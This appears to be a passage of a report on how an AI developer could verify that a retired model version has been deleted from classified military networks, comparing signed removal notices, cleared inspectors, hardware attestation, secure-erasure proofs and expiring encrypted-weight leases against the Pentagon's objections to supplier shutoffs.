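OpenAI appears to have arranged a better view of its deployed models. According to its published account of the Pentagon agreement, it operates the safety software around them. Software that checks prompts has to receive them, so OpenAI can probably tell which version is answering and when traffic to the old one stops. The models also run only in the cloud, which leaves fewer places to search for copies.

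This account comes from OpenAI and mainly covers how the military may use the models. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a competitor on the day the Pentagon cut ties with his company. Even if the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, an end to the traffic shows only that users have switched, and the old files may not have been deleted.

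### A notice through a guard

An upward diode can't carry a removal notice back. A guard with an approved high-to-low channel can, once the notice has passed release review.

The reviewer has to consider what an adversary could learn by stealing the notice from the developer. If it reads "Site 2 removed version 4.1 from eight servers on June 3," the adversary learns which model the site was using, roughly how much computing power it has, and when it made the change. If version 4.1 has a known weakness, the lack of a similar notice from Site 3 suggests that Site 3 is still vulnerable.

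A fixed yes-or-no message reveals much less. It also gives malicious software on the high side less room to hide stolen data, because a message chosen from *M* possibilities can carry at most log₂ *M* bits. The table compares four kinds of notice, each sent once a month.

| Notice | Most it can carry | Time needed to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, at a fixed time | 1 bit | 256 months |
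| None or one of the five stages of removal, at a fixed time | 2.6 bits | 100 months |
| One fixed word, sent at any second of a 30-day month | 21 bits | 13 months |
| Log with 27 lines of 200 characters | About 35,000 bits | One message |

The third row is a covert timing channel, like the one that diode acknowledgements can create. A malicious program could choose any of the 2,592,000 seconds in a 30-day month to send the word. The operator can close this channel by sending an answer at noon on the first of every month, whether or not anything has changed.

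The second row seems the best trade-off. With an extra bit and a half, the developer learns whether the operator has only switched users to another model or has also sanitized the storage. Because only six values are permitted, a filter could check each message without a human reader, though officials would still have to approve the flow.

A digital signature added before release would undo some of this, because a dishonest signer can hide a message inside a valid signature, as the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons showed in the 1980s. A common type of signature is 512 bits long and looks random. It is safer for a computer on the low side to sign the notice after release, but the developer then has to trust that computer's operator.

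A truthful answer can be harmful even if it is limited to a few bits. If the operator answers "no" when asked whether an old version is gone, an enemy who sees the answer could infer that a military network still runs a model with a published flaw. The operator could delay each answer by 90 days, but the developer's information would then be 90 days out of date.

### A statement signed by the operator

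A letter is simpler because no file has to leave the classified network. An official who knows that the model is gone can write the letter on an unclassified computer, once someone with authority has decided that the fact of removal is unclassified.

A useful letter would list the hashes of the deleted files, identify the systems it covers, state which stage of removal the operator reached, and mention any copies kept as backups or evidence. The 2014 edition of NIST's sanitization guide includes a sample certificate with spaces for a drive's serial number, the method of erasure and the person who checked the result. The operator could keep a certificate that detailed on the classified network and confirm in the letter only that it exists.

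Without such a form, officials tend to report that access has been cut off, rather than that the weights have been deleted. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management said it had blocked Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Securities and Exchange Commission ordered staff to make sure Claude was no longer "visible or accessible". The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until further guidance, which left it free to switch Claude back on. These statements were probably good enough for civilian agencies that used Claude as an online service and held no weights. On the classified networks in the earlier example, an administrator could truthfully make the same statements with all 27 copies still in place.

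The chief information officer's memo in March went further and ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the memo without mentioning any requirement to report back to Anthropic.

Several organizations may have to sign statements confirming removal, because each can vouch only for the systems it controls. Anthropic, for example, delivered its models to the department or to a prime contractor. If five custodians must report and each report has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is about 77%, assuming independent errors. A developer that suspected a false statement could sue, but most of the evidence would be on networks it can't see.

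The duty to send a statement also has to outlast the contract. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. A clause that ended with those contracts would have lapsed just when Anthropic needed it.

### Inspection by cleared staff

An employee of the developer with a security clearance could check much of what the developer would otherwise have to trust from a letter. They could search disks for files that match the developer's hashes, read the deletion logs, ask who made compressed versions, and watch an administrator erase a drive.

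A clearance alone doesn't get anyone into the server room. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance but couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government has to admit an inspector to each network, and to any compartment where someone may have copied the model. An inspector admitted only to the Secret network in the earlier example could account for some of the copies there but none of the five on the Top Secret servers.

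The inspector also has to follow the rule on downward flow when talking to colleagues. If an inspection finds the old version on two forgotten machines, the inspector can have it deleted on the spot but may be allowed to tell the company only that the inspection is complete. It would help to agree in advance on a few phrases that officials have cleared for release. These would serve the same purpose as the fixed notice, but the sender would be better informed.

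OpenAI seems well placed to confirm removal, since it already has cleared staff working with the deployment. But its access could end with its contract, and a developer has the most reason to check for removal when a customer is leaving. Amodei's offers to help remove Claude could have led to an inspection at that stage. The California ruling records the offers but doesn't mention anyone accepting them.

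### What a machine can prove about itself

Inspectors and officials can make mistakes or lie, so a developer might prefer a technical proof. Hardware attestation lets a computer prove to an outsider which software it has started. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that does this roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
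2. As the server starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. The serving software does the same for the weights it loads.
3. The chip combines each hash *h* with a running value *R* by computing *R*(new) = H(*R*(old), *h*), where H is a hash function. No program can set *R* directly, so its final value depends on everything the server loaded, in order.
4. A verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs *R* together with that number. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
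5. The verifier checks the signature and compares *R* with the value that the approved software and the new weights should produce.

A diode lets the random number through to the classified network but blocks the signed answer from coming back. An official on the high side would therefore have to carry out the last step and report the result by letter or through a guard.

A correct answer shows that the server loaded the new version when it last started, but not what else is on the disk. All eight serving machines in the earlier example could pass the test with the old 800 GB model still on their drives. The test is stronger if the measured software includes a program that searches the drives and deletes old versions, because the verifier then knows that the genuine program ran. The program will still miss any copies on storage it can't reach.

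The operator also has physical possession of the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel processors, an attack they called TEE.fail. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary machine's answers look genuine. A military laboratory could presumably do the same.

### Proof that a device is empty

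Proof of secure erasure concerns everything in a machine's memory, whereas attestation concerns the software the machine loads. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced proof of secure erasure in 2010 for small devices such as sensors, which may have no security chip.

The verifier sends the device as much random data as it can store. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite everything to hold it. The verifier then sends a fresh key, which the device uses to compute a short hash of all the data. Because the key arrives last, the device can't compute the hash early and discard the data. If it kept even 16 bytes of the old model, it would be missing 128 bits of the random data, and its chance of guessing them would be about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

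The traffic suits a classified network well because nearly all of it goes into the network. To test a drive with 7 TB of space, the verifier sends 7 TB, which takes about 15.6 hours at 1 Gb/s. The answer sent back out is only 32 bytes, but a reviewer would have to release those bytes without being able to interpret them.

The test is also poorly suited to large drives in other ways. The verifier has to know the device's full physical capacity. The drive in the earlier sanitization example had 124 GB that users couldn't reach, and old data there would survive a test that filled only the other 900 GB. The device must also get no outside help during the test, because a server connected to others could move the old model to one of them, pass the test, and copy the model back.

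Neither kind of proof can rule out a copy elsewhere. Suppose two operators with identical networks both delete the old model from every machine, but one first copies it to a drive and locks the drive in a safe. The machines on both networks end up in the same state and return the same responses, so even with a perfect return path from every machine, a developer couldn't tell which operator kept a copy.

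Quantum encryption is a partial exception, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this in 2020 to design an encryption scheme in which a recipient can prove that it deleted an encrypted message. But a chip needs the weights as ordinary numbers to run the model, so the operator would have to decrypt them, and the scheme wouldn't help after that.

### Weights that expire

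The developer could instead make the old version stop working unless it acts to keep it running. It encrypts the weights before delivery and sends the high side short-lived permissions to use them, here called leases. One possible design works like this:

1. Before a server moves to the classified network, its security hardware creates a pair of keys and gives the developer the public one.
2. The developer encrypts the 800 GB model and sends it up by the usual route.
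3. It also sends a lease, a signed file of perhaps a few hundred bytes. The lease contains an expiry date and the model's decryption key, which the developer has encrypted so that only that server's hardware can read it.
4. The hardware checks the signature and date, then decrypts the model in protected memory.
5. The developer sends a new lease before the old one expires. If none arrives, the hardware erases the decryption key and stops the model.

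The developer doesn't need to receive any data back from the classified network. It stops sending leases for the old version and waits for the last one to expire. It can then infer that no properly working server is still running that version, whether or not anyone deleted the files.

Encrypting before delivery can also disable copies that a search would miss. In the earlier example, 22 of the 27 copies were unmodified. If operators stored those 22 encrypted and decrypted them only in protected memory, the last expiry would make them all unusable, including the four backups, the drive in the safe and the five copies on the Top Secret network.

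A shorter lease ends the old version sooner but leaves less time to repair the link. Suppose each lease lasts 30 days and the developer sends a new one every week. The old model can run for up to 30 days after the developer sends the last lease. A model still in use stops only if four deliveries in a row fail. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability of that is 1 in 100 million, but a cut cable or a contract dispute could stop all four.

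The server also needs a clock that its operator can't turn back. The hardware could reject any date earlier than the one in the latest lease and count its own running hours, so resetting the system clock wouldn't extend the lease.

### The objection to a supplier's shutoff

Anthropic told two courts that it couldn't switch off a deployed model. Expiring keys would give it that power, which Michael feared, because the model would stop working within 30 days if Anthropic didn't send a new key.

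The military has good reasons to object even if it trusts the developer. The developer might go bankrupt, lose its signing key in a cyberattack, or send a faulty lease. A network might lose its link during a war, when its users need the model most. According to America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the only outside group to support the government in the D.C. Circuit argued that a supplier's power to withhold or condition access is an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. The court's majority was plainly worried about this too, and Reuters quotes its reference to "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

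The ruling also creates a legal risk for the developer. The statute defines a supply-chain risk to include the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's operation or retirement so as to "deny" its use. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Refusing to renew a lease fits both readings fairly well. To exclude the developer, the Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

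Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the definition to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. An expiry date written openly into a contract would not meet her definition. If the full court rehears the case, it may reject the majority's reading.

The Pentagon may refuse to sign such a contract. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael had already objected to making officials call Anthropic during an operation to request an exception to one of its restrictions. He would probably see a weekly renewal as the same kind of dependence.

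A compromise is to let a government office issue leases as well. The military could then never lose the model because of a supplier, but the developer would have to trust the office's statement that it had stopped issuing leases. If every lease needed both signatures, either side could end the model's use, so the military would again risk losing the model because of a supplier. No division of the signing keys can guarantee both that the government can always keep running the model and that the developer can always stop it.

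Limiting expiry to retired versions would reduce the conflict. The current model would run without a lease, and the operator would agree to put the old one on a timer once its replacement had passed its tests. With a 60-day timer, the operator could still fall back on the old version during those 60 days. But the current model's key would have no expiry date, so the hardware would have to enforce a timer added later. An operator that never delivered the timer to its servers could keep the old version indefinitely without the developer knowing.

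### Copies that outlive the key

Expiry works only while the decryption key and the decrypted weights stay inside the protected hardware. If someone extracts the key, they can decrypt any copy of the file, even after the lease expires. The developer can encrypt the next version with a new key, but can't take back the old one.

The decrypted weights are another weak point, because the chips need them to calculate answers. Without protections against the server's own administrator, an administrator with full control could save the weights from memory to an ordinary disk and then run the model on any suitable machine without a lease. NVIDIA has sold AI chips with such protections since its H100 generation.

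Ordinary engineering could also produce unprotected copies. Staff need the decrypted weights to compress the model or merge an adapter into it. The five derived copies in the earlier example would keep working after the lease expired unless the tools that made them encrypted them under the same terms. The developer could forbid such changes or supply tools that run inside the protected hardware, but either would restrict what the military can do with a model it has paid for.

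If an agency had to preserve the old version as evidence, the developer or a court-approved custodian would need to keep a spare key. As with cryptographic erase, the old model could then be recovered for as long as that key existed.
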